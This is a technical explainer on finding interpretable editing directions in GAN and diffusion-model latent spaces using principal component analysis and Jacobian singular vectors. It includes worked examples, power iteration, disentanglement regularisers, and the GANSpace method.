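# Finding interpretable directions in generative models with principal component analysis and the Jacobian

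## How the dominant directions of a generator are computed

A generative model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that produces new data resembling its training data, such as images of faces or bedrooms, or paragraphs of text. Many such models use a *generator*, a network $G$ that maps a vector of numbers $z$, called the *latent code*, to an output $G(z)$. The set of all possible codes is the *latent space*. To generate a new image, one draws a code at random, usually from a standard Gaussian distribution (each coordinate independent, with mean 0 and variance 1), and runs the network on it.

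Small changes to the code give small changes to the image, and this makes editing possible. Take a *direction*, meaning a unit vector $n$ in the latent space, and replace

$$G(z) \quad\text{by}\quad G(z + \alpha n),$$

where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit and its sign sets which way the edit goes. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, treat this formula as the common ground of earlier editing methods. For some choices of $n$ the change has an obvious name: the head turns, or the face gets older. For most it does not.

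The hard part is finding a good direction $n$. A latent space can have several hundred dimensions, and the distribution of the codes does not help, because a standard Gaussian varies equally in every direction, as Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) note in *GANSpace*. One solution is to generate many images, label each one ("smiling", "not smiling"), and train a classifier on the codes to get a direction for smiles. Shen and Zhou object that this only works for attributes that somebody thought of in advance and can label. Principal component analysis (PCA) and Jacobian analysis need no labels. PCA takes the vectors that a network produces for many random codes and returns the directions in which they vary most. Jacobian analysis takes a single code and returns the small steps that change the output most.

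### Two kinds of generator

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of a generator and a discriminator trained against each other. The discriminator learns to estimate the probability that an image came from the training data, and the generator learns to make the discriminator err as often as possible. After training, the generator makes each image in one pass, without the discriminator. Its first layer turns the code into a vector of values, called an *activation*, each later layer transforms the activation it receives, and the last layer outputs the pixels. Activations can be shifted in the same way as codes, so PCA and Jacobian analysis apply to both.

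Diffusion models, which became the foundation of many modern text-to-image systems according to Shirvani (2026) in *Image Generation Models*, generate an image through many passes of a network. Training uses images with added noise. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, write the noisy version of a clean image $x_0$ at step $t$ as $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\alpha_t$ (unrelated to the edit strength) shrinks as $t$ grows, until the image is almost pure noise at the final step $T$. The network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. Generation starts from pure noise $x_T$. The network predicts the noise in it, the prediction is used to compute a slightly cleaner image, and the process repeats until it reaches $x_0$.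 The DDIM variant adds no new noise during generation, so $x_T$ alone determines the result and can serve as the latent code. The network's innermost activations, called the *h-space*, are another good place to edit.

### PCA: the directions of greatest variance

PCA is much older than either kind of network; its literature goes back to Pearson and Hotelling, long before computers could run it on anything large. It starts from $N$ vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with mean $\mu$. These might be the activations of one layer for $N$ random codes. Their *covariance matrix* is

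$$S = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^T .$$

The diagonal of $S$ gives the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. For any unit vector $a$, the variance of the data along $a$ is $a^T S a$.

Which $a$ makes this as large as possible? Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive the answer with a Lagrange multiplier. To maximise $a^T S a$ while keeping $a^T a = 1$, one maximises $a^T S a - \lambda(a^T a - 1)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

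$$S a = \lambda a .$$

So $a$ must be an eigenvector of $S$, a vector that the matrix stretches without turning. The variance along it is $a^T S a = \lambda a^T a = \lambda$, its eigenvalue. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component, the second has the largest variance among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. Statisticians often use "principal component" for the data's coordinates along these vectors, but work on generative models mostly uses it for the vectors themselves. Component $k$ accounts for a fraction $\lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$ of the total variance.

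Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate principal component analysis with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance and the second for 16.7%, so a two-dimensional plot of the teeth preserves over 95% of the variance in the nine measurements. All nine measurements have weights of the same sign in the first component, so it is natural to interpret it as overall size. The second component contrasts the three length measurements with the heights and widths, so it describes shape.

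If $a$ is an eigenvector then so is $-a$, so the sign of a component is arbitrary, and software may return the "older" direction on one run and the "younger" direction on the next. Variance also depends on units. Changing one measurement from centimetres to millimetres multiplies its variance by a hundred, which can turn the first component towards that measurement. Statisticians often avoid this by dividing each variable by its standard deviation, but this gives different components.

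### The Jacobian: the steps with the greatest effect

PCA describes a cloud of many samples. The Jacobian describes what the generator does near one code. If $z$ has $m$ coordinates and the output has $n$, the *Jacobian* $J$ is the $n \times m$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the partial derivative of output $i$ with respect to coordinate $j$ of the code. For a unit vector $v$ and a small number $\varepsilon$,

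$$G(z + \varepsilon v) \approx G(z) + \varepsilon J v ,$$

so the length $\|Jv\|$ measures how strongly the output responds to a small step along $v$. Its square is $v^T J^T J v$. The $m \times m$ matrix $J^T J$ is the *pullback metric*: it measures a small latent step by the size of the change that the step causes in the output.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the steps of greatest effect. Any matrix has the form $J = U \Sigma V^T$, where the columns $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of $V$ (the *right singular vectors*) are unit vectors at right angles to one another in the latent space, the columns $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of $U$ (the *left singular vectors*) are the same in the output space, and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$ on its diagonal. The vectors come in pairs:

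$$J v_i = \sigma_i u_i .$$

A small step along $v_i$ moves the output along $u_i$ by $\sigma_i$ times the length of the step. $J$ therefore maps a small sphere of steps around $z$ to an ellipsoid of output changes whose axes have lengths proportional to the $\sigma_i$.

That the longest axis belongs to $v_1$ takes two lines to prove. Write an arbitrary unit vector as $v = \sum_i c_i v_i$ with $\sum_i c_i^2 = 1$. Since the $u_i$ are at right angles,

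$$\|Jv\|^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 c_i^2 \;\le\; \sigma_1^2 \sum_i c_i^2 = \sigma_1^2 ,$$

and $v = v_1$ attains the bound. Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2019), in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, get to the same place through $J^T J$, whose eigenvectors are exactly the $v_i$, with eigenvalues $\sigma_i^2$. They also extend the result down the list: $v_2$ has the greatest effect among steps at right angles to $v_1$, and so on. The problem has the same form as PCA, with $J^T J$ in the place of $S$.

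Since the $u_i$ are mutually perpendicular, the pixel changes caused by different $v_i$ have zero inner product. Two such changes can still affect the same part of the image, such as the mouth.

### Where the two calculations coincide

The two methods look at different things, a cloud of vectors and a table of derivatives, but in one simple case they give the same answer. Suppose the generator is linear, $G(z) = Az$ for a fixed matrix $A$, and $z$ is standard Gaussian. The codes have mean zero and the identity matrix $I$ as their covariance, so the covariance of the outputs is

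$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Az)(Az)^T\big] = A\,\mathbb{E}[zz^T]\,A^T = A A^T .$$

Substituting $A = U\Sigma V^T$ cancels the $V$'s and gives $AA^T = U\Sigma\Sigma^T U^T$. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the columns of $U$, and its non-zero eigenvalues are the squares $\sigma_i^2$. The principal components of the outputs are therefore the left singular vectors of $A$. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021) observe in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models* that a linear map and its Jacobian coincide, so $J = A$ at every code and Jacobian analysis returns the right singular vectors of $A$. Since $Av_i = \sigma_i u_i$, the Jacobian gives the latent step $v_i$ that produces the pattern of output variation $u_i$ found by PCA. Both methods rank the directions in the same order.

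The argument depends on both assumptions. If the codes had some other covariance $C$, the outputs would have covariance $ACA^T$, and the PCA result would depend on how widely the codes spread in each direction, while the Jacobian would not. If $G$ is nonlinear, as every real generator is, $J$ differs from one code to the next and the two methods give different directions.

A case small enough to do by hand has two latent coordinates and two outputs:

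$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^T A = A A^T = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $A^T A$ by $(1,1)$ gives $(9,9)$, and multiplying it by $(1,-1)$ gives $(1,-1)$. The eigenvalues are 9 and 1, so the singular values are 3 and 1. The first direction is $v_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ and the second is $v_2 = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The first carries $9/(9+1)$, or 90%, of the output variance. (Because this $A$ is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, $u_i$ and $v_i$ happen to have the same coordinates. In general they do not even have the same length.)

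Now let the first output stand for "age", or how old a face looks, and the second for "glasses", or how clearly the face is wearing them. Their covariance is 4 and each has a variance of 5, so their correlation is 0.8. A unit step along each of four latent directions has the following effects.

| Latent direction | Change in age | Change in glasses | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ | 2.12 | 2.12 | 3 |
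| $v_2 = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$ | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |
| $(2,-1)/\sqrt5$ | 1.34 | 0 | 1.34 |
| $(-1,2)/\sqrt5$ | 0 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

The top direction is *entangled*, meaning that it changes several nameable attributes at once. It ages the face and adds glasses in equal measure. The last two rows show separate directions for age and glasses, but neither method returns them. Their effect is moderate, and they are not perpendicular (their inner product is −0.8), so no method that returns perpendicular directions could produce both.

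In a GAN that generates faces, Shen and Zhou found that a single direction changes both age and eyeglasses. They attributed this to the training photographs, in which older people are more likely to wear glasses.

The dominant directions also depend on the units of the outputs. Multiplying the "glasses" values by ten turns the first latent direction from $(0.71, 0.71)$ to about $(0.45, 0.89)$ and raises its share of the variance above 99%, though the generator is the same. For images, the outputs are usually pixel values, so a change of background can easily outweigh a pair of eyes closing.

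PCA maximises variance, and Jacobian analysis maximises the length of the output change. Neither criterion depends on what the outputs represent, so each method would return the same vectors if the two outputs were instead the voltages at two points in a circuit.

### Finding the top directions without writing down the Jacobian

PCA on a real network needs no derivatives. One runs the generator on many random codes, stores the activations and decomposes their covariance matrix. The Jacobian is harder to work with because of its size. *JIVE* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses FLUX.1-schnell, a text-to-image model trained by flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network learns the velocity that carries noise towards an image. At 512 × 512 pixels, the model's codes have 64 × 64 × 16 = 65,536 coordinates. The method needs the Jacobian of the predicted end point with respect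 to the current code, which has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns, or about 4.3 billion entries.

Only the first few singular vectors matter, though, and *power iteration* finds them with products of $J$ and vectors, never $J$ itself:

1. Draw a random vector $w$ in the latent space.
2. Compute $Jw$.
3. Multiply the result by $J^T$, which gives $J^T J w$.
4. Rescale it to length 1, call it $w$ and return to step 2.

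The starting vector can be written as $w = \sum_i a_i v_i$. As Zhang and colleagues explain, multiplying by $J$ scales the part of $w$ along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i$ and maps it to $u_i$, and multiplying by $J^T$ scales it by $\sigma_i$ again and maps it back to $v_i$. One round therefore multiplies each $a_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$, and $k$ rounds multiply it by $\sigma_i^{2k}$, so the part along $v_1$ outgrows the others. In the age-and-glasses example, successive rounds without rescaling take $(1,0)$, which is 45° from the top direction $(1,1)$, to $(5,4)$, $(41,40)$ and $(365,364)$. The third result is within a fraction of a degree of the top direction. Convergence is fast here because $\sigma_1^2$ is nine times $\sigma_2^2$. It is slow when the top two singular values are close, and when they are equal there is no single top direction.

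Each of the two products takes about as much computation as running the network a few times. One can approximate $Jw$, the *Jacobian-vector product*, by running the network at $z$ and at $z + \varepsilon w$, subtracting, and dividing by $\varepsilon$. Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes it exactly by carrying the derivative through the layers from first to last. For $J^T u$, the *vector-Jacobian product*, with $u = Jw$, one uses reverse-mode differentiation, which works from the last layer back to the first. Every deep-learning library has reverse mode, because ordinary training uses it to compute gradients. Some libraries lacked forward mode, and Ramesh and colleagues describe a workaround. Since $J^T u$ is a linear function of $u$, differentiating it with respect to $u$, again by reverse mode, gives products with $J$. One could also assemble the whole matrix this way, a column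 per forward product or a row per reverse product, but for FLUX that would take 65,536 products.

Zhang and colleagues timed the steps on one A100 graphics processor. A single forward pass of FLUX.1-schnell took 0.307 seconds, a Jacobian-vector product computed by subtraction took 0.617 seconds, and a full round with $J^T J$ took 1.302 seconds, while memory rose from 22.3 to 35.4 gigabytes. They wanted to make the model's images more varied by nudging the starting noise along sensitive directions, and a single round already helped. Isolating one direction to examine and name it takes more rounds, because after the first round the vector is still a blend of many $v_i$, weighted by $\sigma_i^2$.

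An editor usually wants several directions. Haas and colleagues update all $k$ vectors in parallel and make them perpendicular again after every round, because otherwise they would all converge towards $v_1$. The alternative is to find $v_1$, remove it from the problem and start again for $v_2$. Ramesh and colleagues point out that any error in $v_1$ then makes $v_2$ less accurate, and that $k$ directions at $T$ rounds each take $kT$ rounds in sequence.

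Researchers still compute the full matrix when the model is small enough. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) does so for a diffusion model of tiny face images, where $J$ is 1024 × 1024 and an exact SVD is feasible at every step. It switches to power iteration for Stable Diffusion v1.4, a full-sized text-to-image model. The number of directions worth computing depends on the purpose. In *Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds* (2026), which uses the Jacobian to steer images towards a style, keeping $v_1$ alone worked nearly as well as keeping several directions and took much less computation. Discovering attributes requires more directions, since the later ones may be those with a recognisable effect.

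However many vectors one computes, they are specific to the latent code at which the Jacobian was evaluated. After a step to another code, the Jacobian changes and the iteration has to run again. The procedure that Haas and colleagues use accepts starting vectors, so the previous result can replace the random initialization.

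## Following the Jacobian through a GAN's latent space

Ramesh and colleagues extended an edit beyond the neighbourhood of a single code by taking a small step, recomputing the Jacobian's singular vectors and stepping again. They wanted a *disentangled* latent space, in which each coordinate of the code controls only one attribute of the image. In an ordinary GAN, changing a single coordinate usually alters the image unpredictably.

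### Controls around one image

At a code $z_0$, the leading eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_r$ of $J^TJ$ (the right singular vectors of $J$) provide a new set of controls:

$$G(z_0 + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_r v_r).$$

Each $\alpha_i$ works like a slider. To find out whether people could name what the sliders do, Ramesh and colleagues took GANs trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and moved codes the same fixed distance along the leading eigenvectors and along random directions. The eigenvectors, especially the first, often gave the most drastic changes, and these changes tended to stay within one attribute. For one face, though, the eigenvectors and attributes did not match one to one. The first two eigenvectors changed hair length and the orientation of the head, the third shortened the fringe, the fourth and fifth changed the background colour, and the sixth and seventh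 changed the hair colour.

### Curved paths

To carry an edit further, the procedure follows the $k$-th eigenvector from code to code:

1. Compute the eigenvectors of $J^TJ$ at the current code and take the $k$-th, $w$.
2. If $w$ has a negative inner product with the previous direction, replace it with $-w$.
3. Blend it with the previous direction: $w \leftarrow \rho\, w_{\text{prev}} + (1-\rho)\, w$.
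4. Move the code by a small step $\alpha$ along $w$ and return to step 1.

Step 2 is needed because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so without the check the path could double back. Step 3 smooths the path. With $\rho = 0.99$, each new eigenvector contributes only 1% of the next direction, so the path takes roughly a hundred steps to change direction substantially.

Ramesh and colleagues first ran this on dSprites, a dataset of white squares, ellipses and hearts on a black background that differ in shape, size, rotation and position. Their GAN's latent code had only three numbers, so they could plot the paths, but this also left fewer coordinates than attributes. Along the first path, the generator shrank a square, turned it into a heart, enlarged the heart and then began to rotate it. Only one or two attributes changed at any point, but the path as a whole had no single meaning.

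On CelebA, paths along the first eigenvector from four different codes changed four different things: the azimuth of the head (how far it turns to the side), the gender, the hair length and the hair colour. From a fifth code, the first eigenvector mainly changed azimuth, the second gender, the third age, and the fifth hair colour and facial hair. An eigenvector's rank depends on how much it changes the pixels compared with the other directions at that code, so the same rank can correspond to different attributes in different pictures. For example, a change of hair colour affects many more pixels on someone with long hair than on someone who is nearly bald.

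These paths were fairly short. The face paths used no smoothing and ran for at most 200 steps of 0.015, a maximum length of 3. Two random codes in that GAN's 128-dimensional latent space are typically about 16 apart.

Following a vector by its rank can also fail. If the two largest singular values cross along the path, the first and second eigenvectors swap places, and the path turns sharply towards a different attribute. The sign check cannot prevent this, since the old and new directions are perpendicular. This may be part of what happened on dSprites. In *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) avoid these turns by choosing, at each new point, the singular vector most similar to the last direction, whatever its rank. They worked with StyleGAN2, a GAN in which a small *mapping network* turns the random code $z$ into an intermediate code $w$, and they took the Jacobian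 of the mapping network alone. That took about 0.05 seconds on an ordinary graphics card. They left the Ramesh method out of their main comparison because it needed hours to find a direction for one image. Much of that time can be saved by using power iteration, with which Khrulkov and colleagues obtained a singular vector in a few seconds, even for GANs with very high-resolution output.

### Straightening the paths during training

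A user would rather turn one coordinate than recompute an eigenvector two hundred times. Ramesh and colleagues therefore added a *regulariser*, an extra penalty in the generator's training objective, that pushes $v_1$ towards the first coordinate axis $e_1$, $v_2$ towards $e_2$, and so on. For the first eigenvector, let $\hat v$ be an estimate of $v_1$ from a few rounds of power iteration, scaled to length 1, with coordinates $\hat v^{(1)}, \dots, \hat v^{(m)}$. The penalty is

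$$R_1 = -\big(\hat v^{(1)}\big)^2 + \sum_{i=2}^{m} \big(\hat v^{(i)}\big)^2 = 1 - 2\big(\hat v^{(1)}\big)^2 ,$$

which falls from 1, when $\hat v$ is perpendicular to the first axis, to −1 when it lies along it.

They used a shortcut for the later eigenvectors. If $v_1$ already equals $e_1$, setting the first coordinate of the $v_2$ estimate to zero after each round is enough to keep that estimate perpendicular to $v_1$, so all $k$ estimates can run in parallel. That assumption is false early in training, and the alignment never appeared when all the eigenvectors had equal weight. Giving the earlier eigenvectors more weight fixed this, with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for $k = 3$. In the three-dimensional dSprites GAN, the paths then became straight lines along the axes.

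To check whether the coordinates had also become interpretable, they used an existing test. Each trial takes pairs of dSprites images that share one attribute, such as size, and differ at random in the others. It converts the images into latent codes and averages the absolute differences between the paired codes. A simple linear classifier then predicts from those averages which attribute the pairs shared. If size has a coordinate to itself, that coordinate's average difference will be close to zero when the pairs share size, which makes the task easy. Guessing among the four attributes would score 25%.

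| Representation | Score |
|---|---|
| β-VAE | 99.23 |
| GAN with the alignment regulariser | 92.34 |
| PCA of the images | 84.90 |
| InfoGAN | 73.5 |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.58 |
| Raw pixels | 45.75 |

A variational autoencoder (VAE) jointly trains an encoder, which turns images into codes, and a decoder, which turns the codes back into images. The β-VAE puts extra weight on keeping the codes close to a standard Gaussian. InfoGAN is a GAN with an added objective that makes some of the latent coordinates recoverable from the image.

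The comparison is not quite fair to the GAN, which has no encoder. Ramesh and colleagues had to train one after the GAN was finished, and it did not always find a code that reproduced the image, which may have lowered the GAN's score. But they did not score the same GAN without the regulariser, so we can't tell how much of the 92.34 comes from the alignment. PCA, which has no built-in information about shapes, scores within eight points of it on these very simple images.

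The separation was less clean on faces. With 16 eigenvectors to align, coordinates 1 to 3 all changed the darkness of the hair, 4 to 6 all involved smiling, and 12 and 13 both moved the parting. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this overlap to imperfect alignment, since each eigenvector still had some weight on neighbouring axes on average. Yet the run with 32 eigenvectors to align had the least clear alignment and produced the most separate, nameable controls. They also found that several eigenvectors of a β-VAE lie close to coordinate axes without any special penalty, but that moving along those axes did not reliably change just one attribute.

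### Penalising overlap directly

When the eigenvectors of $J^TJ$ lie along the coordinate axes, $J^TJ$ is a diagonal matrix. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product of two columns of $J$, the output changes caused by coordinates $i$ and $j$, so a diagonal matrix means that these changes are perpendicular. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*, penalise the overlaps themselves:

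$$\mathcal{L}_J = \sum_{i \ne j} \left( \frac{\partial G}{\partial z_i}^{T} \frac{\partial G}{\partial z_j} \right)^{2},$$

summed over several layers of the generator. This needs no eigenvectors, and it does not matter which coordinate has the largest effect.

They built on a slightly older penalty from *The Hessian Penalty* (Peebles, Peebles and colleagues, 2020). For each output value, the *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives $\partial^2 G/\partial z_i \partial z_j$, and an off-diagonal entry of zero means that the effect of changing $z_i$ does not depend on $z_j$. The penalty is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. If $v$ is a random vector of +1s and −1s, the variance of $v^THv$ is exactly twice that sum, so Peebles and colleagues could estimate the penalty without computing the matrix, using as few as two random vectors and some extra runs of the generator.

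Either penalty can be zero when the other is not. The linear generator $A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ from the age-and-glasses example has no second derivatives, so its Hessian penalty is zero. Its columns have an inner product of 4, so its Jacobian penalty is $4^2 + 4^2 = 32$. Now suppose the outputs are the positions of points on the edge of a shape, with one coordinate setting the shape's size and another its rotation. Enlarging the shape moves each point outwards and rotating it moves each point sideways. These directions are perpendicular, so the Jacobian penalty is zero. But the points travel further per degree when the shape is larger, so a mixed second derivative is not zero, and the Hessian penalty is positive even though size and rotation are a sensible pair of controls.

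In Wei and colleagues' experiments on dSprites, the Hessian penalty mixed up size with shape and rotation with position. The Jacobian penalty gave horizontal position, vertical position, rotation, size and shape a coordinate each, and left the sixth coordinate with no effect. Wei and colleagues also scored how well one can tell from a pair of images which coordinate changed. On simple computer-rendered scenes with one object, an ordinary GAN scored 27.2, the Hessian penalty 71.3 and the Jacobian penalty 76.9. With two objects the scores were 25.5, 42.9 and 48.8, and on a mixture of shoe photographs and outline drawings they were only 15.5, 28.6 and 32.3. Separating the coordinates can also reduce image quality. On the two-object scenes, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, rose from 5.5 to 10.7, where lower is better.

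Both penalties can suppress coordinates that are not needed to represent the data. Peebles and colleagues trained a GAN with 12 coordinates on images of a red cube that differed only in the cube's position along a line, and 11 of the coordinates had almost no effect on the output. With two objects, however, one coordinate changed the colour of both, although the colours were independent in the data.

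Perpendicular changes also don't have to correspond to attributes we can name. In the age-and-glasses example, using $v_1$ and $v_2$ as the new coordinates makes the Jacobian penalty zero without changing the distribution of outputs, but the first coordinate is then the entangled direction. No linear generator with independent coordinates can control each attribute with its own coordinate and also reproduce their correlation of 0.8.

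### Deeper layers and single regions

Retraining a large GAN takes a lot of compute, so Khrulkov and colleagues looked for directions in GANs that were already trained. Their method, DeepSpectral, computes the Jacobian of a deeper layer of StyleGAN2 with respect to the intermediate code $w$ at one fixed point, and uses its top singular vectors as *global* directions, the same for every image. They hoped deeper layers would reveal directions that the first few do not. To score the directions, they again had to train an encoder, on 500,000 generated images. They used the mutual information gap, which is high when one coordinate carries much more information about each attribute than the next most informative one.

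The results were mixed. On 3D Shapes, a set of simple rendered objects, DeepSpectral averaged 0.398, against 0.216 for directions taken from the generator's weights and 0.188 for PCA. On rendered cars it averaged 0.098, lower than the weight-based directions (0.137) and PCA (0.143), and its scores tended to vary more with the random seed. A Jacobian computed at one point may not describe the rest of the latent space well.

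Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Rank Subspaces in GANs*, used the Jacobian for local edits. In their method, LowRankGAN, a person marks a region of one image, say the eyes, and so supplies part of the meaning before the calculation starts. Using only the rows of $J$ for pixels in that region gives the directions that change the eyes most. These also change the nose, mouth and hair, so the method repeats the calculation for the rest of the image, collects the directions with a real effect there as the columns of a matrix $B_1$, and subtracts that part from the eye direction $v$:

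$$p = v - B_1 B_1^T v .$$

What remains lies in the *null space* of the surroundings, the set of small steps that leave them unchanged.

In practice nearly every direction has some effect everywhere, and subtracting all of them would leave nothing. Zhu and colleagues assume that the true $J^TJ$ has low rank, meaning that only a few directions matter, and that noise has corrupted a small share of its entries. They split the matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part and discard the sparse part. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022 paper) disputes this assumption. As the split discards more, the estimated rank keeps falling until the discarded part is more than half the size of the original matrix, so the number of directions that matter depends heavily on how much the split is set to discard.

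The edits still worked well. The projection cut the mean squared change outside the region from 0.0014 to 0.00099 for closing the eyes and from 0.00063 to 0.00020 for closing the mouth. A direction found on a single face closed the eyes of around 90% of 10,000 others, so some local directions carry over to other images. Twelve students with a background in computer vision compared edits that added a smile, and 56.0% of their votes went to LowRankGAN, 37.6% to the weight-based directions and 5.4% to PCA. The method had trouble closing one eye without the other. *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs* (2022) addresses the same problem by searching for directions that have a large effect inside the region and little outside it.

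Later papers applied the idea to diffusion models. *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2024) applies the null-space projection to the Jacobian of the clean image that the network predicts from a noisy one. It does this partway through denoising, where the rank of that Jacobian is lowest and a few singular vectors are enough. *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* (2024) differentiates with respect to the h-space instead, and splits the Jacobian of each image region into a part shared with the other regions and a part specific to that region.

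## GANSpace: principal components of a GAN's activations

Most of these Jacobian methods start from a single image, while GANSpace, a method by Härkönen and colleagues, starts from a million random codes. It runs PCA on the vectors that an early part of the generator computes from these codes, and turns the components into sliders that work on every image. On a fast desktop computer, the calculation took about two minutes for StyleGAN2 and an hour and a half for BigGAN, a GAN that generates photographs in the thousand categories of ImageNet.

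### From a million codes to a set of sliders

In StyleGAN and its successor StyleGAN2, the mapping network turns $z$ into an intermediate code $w$, and both codes have 512 coordinates. A second network, the synthesis network, receives $w$ at every layer and builds the image. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) give a reason to expect less entangled directions in $w$ than in $z$. Suppose the training photographs contain no long-haired men. Because $z$ has to follow a fixed Gaussian, the generator must bend the relation between codes and attributes so that no code produces a long-haired man. The distribution of $w$ isn't fixed in advance, so the mapping network can undo much of this bending.

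This also gives PCA something to find, because the $w$ vectors do not vary equally in every direction. GANSpace draws $N = 10^6$ codes, maps them to $w_1, \dots, w_N$, and computes the principal components of these vectors. With the components as the columns of a matrix $P$, an edit is

$$w' = w + Px ,$$

where $x_k$ is the position of slider $k$. All the sliders start at zero.

BigGAN has no $w$, and PCA on $z$ is useless because the codes are equally spread in all directions. Härkönen and colleagues therefore ran PCA on the activations of the first linear layer. This gives directions in activation space, but an edit has to change $z$ itself because BigGAN's later layers also take $z$ as a direct input. Shifting only the early activation would leave those layers using the old code.

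They find that change by regression. Let $y_j$ be the activation for code $z_j$, and $\mu$ the mean activation. The coordinate of sample $j$ along component $p_k$ is $x_{jk} = p_k^T(y_j - \mu)$. The latent direction $d_k$ is the vector that best predicts the codes from these coordinates, in the least-squares sense:

$$d_k = \arg\min_{d} \sum_{j} \| x_{jk}\, d - z_j \|^2 = \frac{\sum_j x_{jk}\, z_j}{\sum_j x_{jk}^2} .$$

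Setting the derivative to zero gives the second form, a weighted sum of the codes in which codes that score high on the component get positive weights and codes that score low get negative weights. If the $d_k$ are the columns of $D$, the edit is $z' = z + Dx$.

For a linear layer one can work out what the regression returns. Write the layer as $y = Az + b$, with singular values $\sigma_k$ and singular vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$. The $k$-th component of the activations is $u_k$, so $x_{jk} = \sigma_k v_k^T z_j$. For standard Gaussian codes, the average of $x_{jk} z_j$ is $\sigma_k v_k$ and the average of $x_{jk}^2$ is $\sigma_k^2$, which gives

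$$d_k = v_k / \sigma_k .$$

The regression therefore recovers the component's right singular vector, scaled so that moving the slider by one unit moves the activation by one unit along $u_k$. For a nonlinear layer, the regression captures only the linear part of the relation between codes and coordinates.

Härkönen and colleagues report that the principal components for one BigGAN class were identical to those for another in the cases they tested. If the class enters this first layer only as an added constant, it shifts the mean of the activations without changing their covariance, so the components must be the same. The largest components also had the same visible effect across classes, which is more informative. For example, the seventh component zoomed in or out in every class they tried.

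### The components of StyleGAN2's faces

Most of the detailed findings concern a StyleGAN2 trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a set of portrait photographs aligned so that the face is always in the same place. The first 100 of the 512 principal components of $w$ account for 85% of its variance, the first 200 for 92.5%, and the first 400 for 98.5%. If the variance were spread evenly, 100 components would account for about 20%.

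To see how this affects the images, Härkönen and colleagues took random $w$ vectors, kept only their coordinates on the first $K$ components, and generated the images again. The first 100 components preserved nearly all of the face's overall appearance, and the other 412 made small adjustments to shape and tone.

PCA guarantees that the coordinates are uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other in more complicated ways. GANSpace therefore also measures the mutual information of pairs of coordinates, which is how much the uncertainty about one coordinate falls once the other is known. It was at most 0.3 bits, while the total uncertainty about a coordinate, its entropy, was between 6.9 and 8.7 bits. Even 0.3 bits may be too high, because the estimate spread a million samples over a million histogram cells, and sparse histograms tend to exaggerate dependence. Each coordinate also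 had a single-peaked, nearly Gaussian distribution, and the faces do not form separate clusters for, say, people with and without glasses. One could almost replace the mapping network by drawing each coordinate separately.

Independent coordinates can each mix several attributes. In the age-and-glasses example, the coordinates along the two principal components are exactly independent, but moving along the first component still both ages the face and adds glasses.

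The components for faces include such mixtures. The first changes gender expression fairly cleanly, while the second turns the head and changes gender together. In all the models Härkönen and colleagues explored, large changes of geometry and viewpoint occurred only in roughly the first 20 components. Later components kept the layout and changed the background, the object's appearance or its details.

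Härkönen and colleagues showed this with a StyleGAN2 trained on cats. When they fixed the first eight coordinates and randomised the other 504, the cats kept roughly the same pose and camera angle but had different fur and backgrounds. When they randomised the first eight and fixed the rest, they got what looked like the same cat in new poses. As a control, they repeated both steps with a random set of perpendicular directions. Randomising all but eight of these changed almost everything in the image, while randomising only those eight changed almost nothing.

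The control is weaker than it looks because eight random directions out of 512 hold on average 1.6% of the variance, so they could hardly have had much effect, whatever features they represented. A stricter control would compare the leading components with other directions of similar variance, such as random mixtures of the first 20. The amount of variance cannot explain why pose separates from appearance in the cat images, though this separation depends on the dataset. In datasets of aligned images, the leading components often change style as well, and with it the apparent identity.

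### Confining a component to a few layers

An edit normally adds a principal component to the copy of $w$ that goes to each layer of the synthesis network. A *layer-wise edit* adds it only to the copies that go to some layers. The second component mixes head rotation with gender. When Härkönen and colleagues added it only at the first three of the network's 18 layers, the head still turned, but gender expression and identity changed much less.

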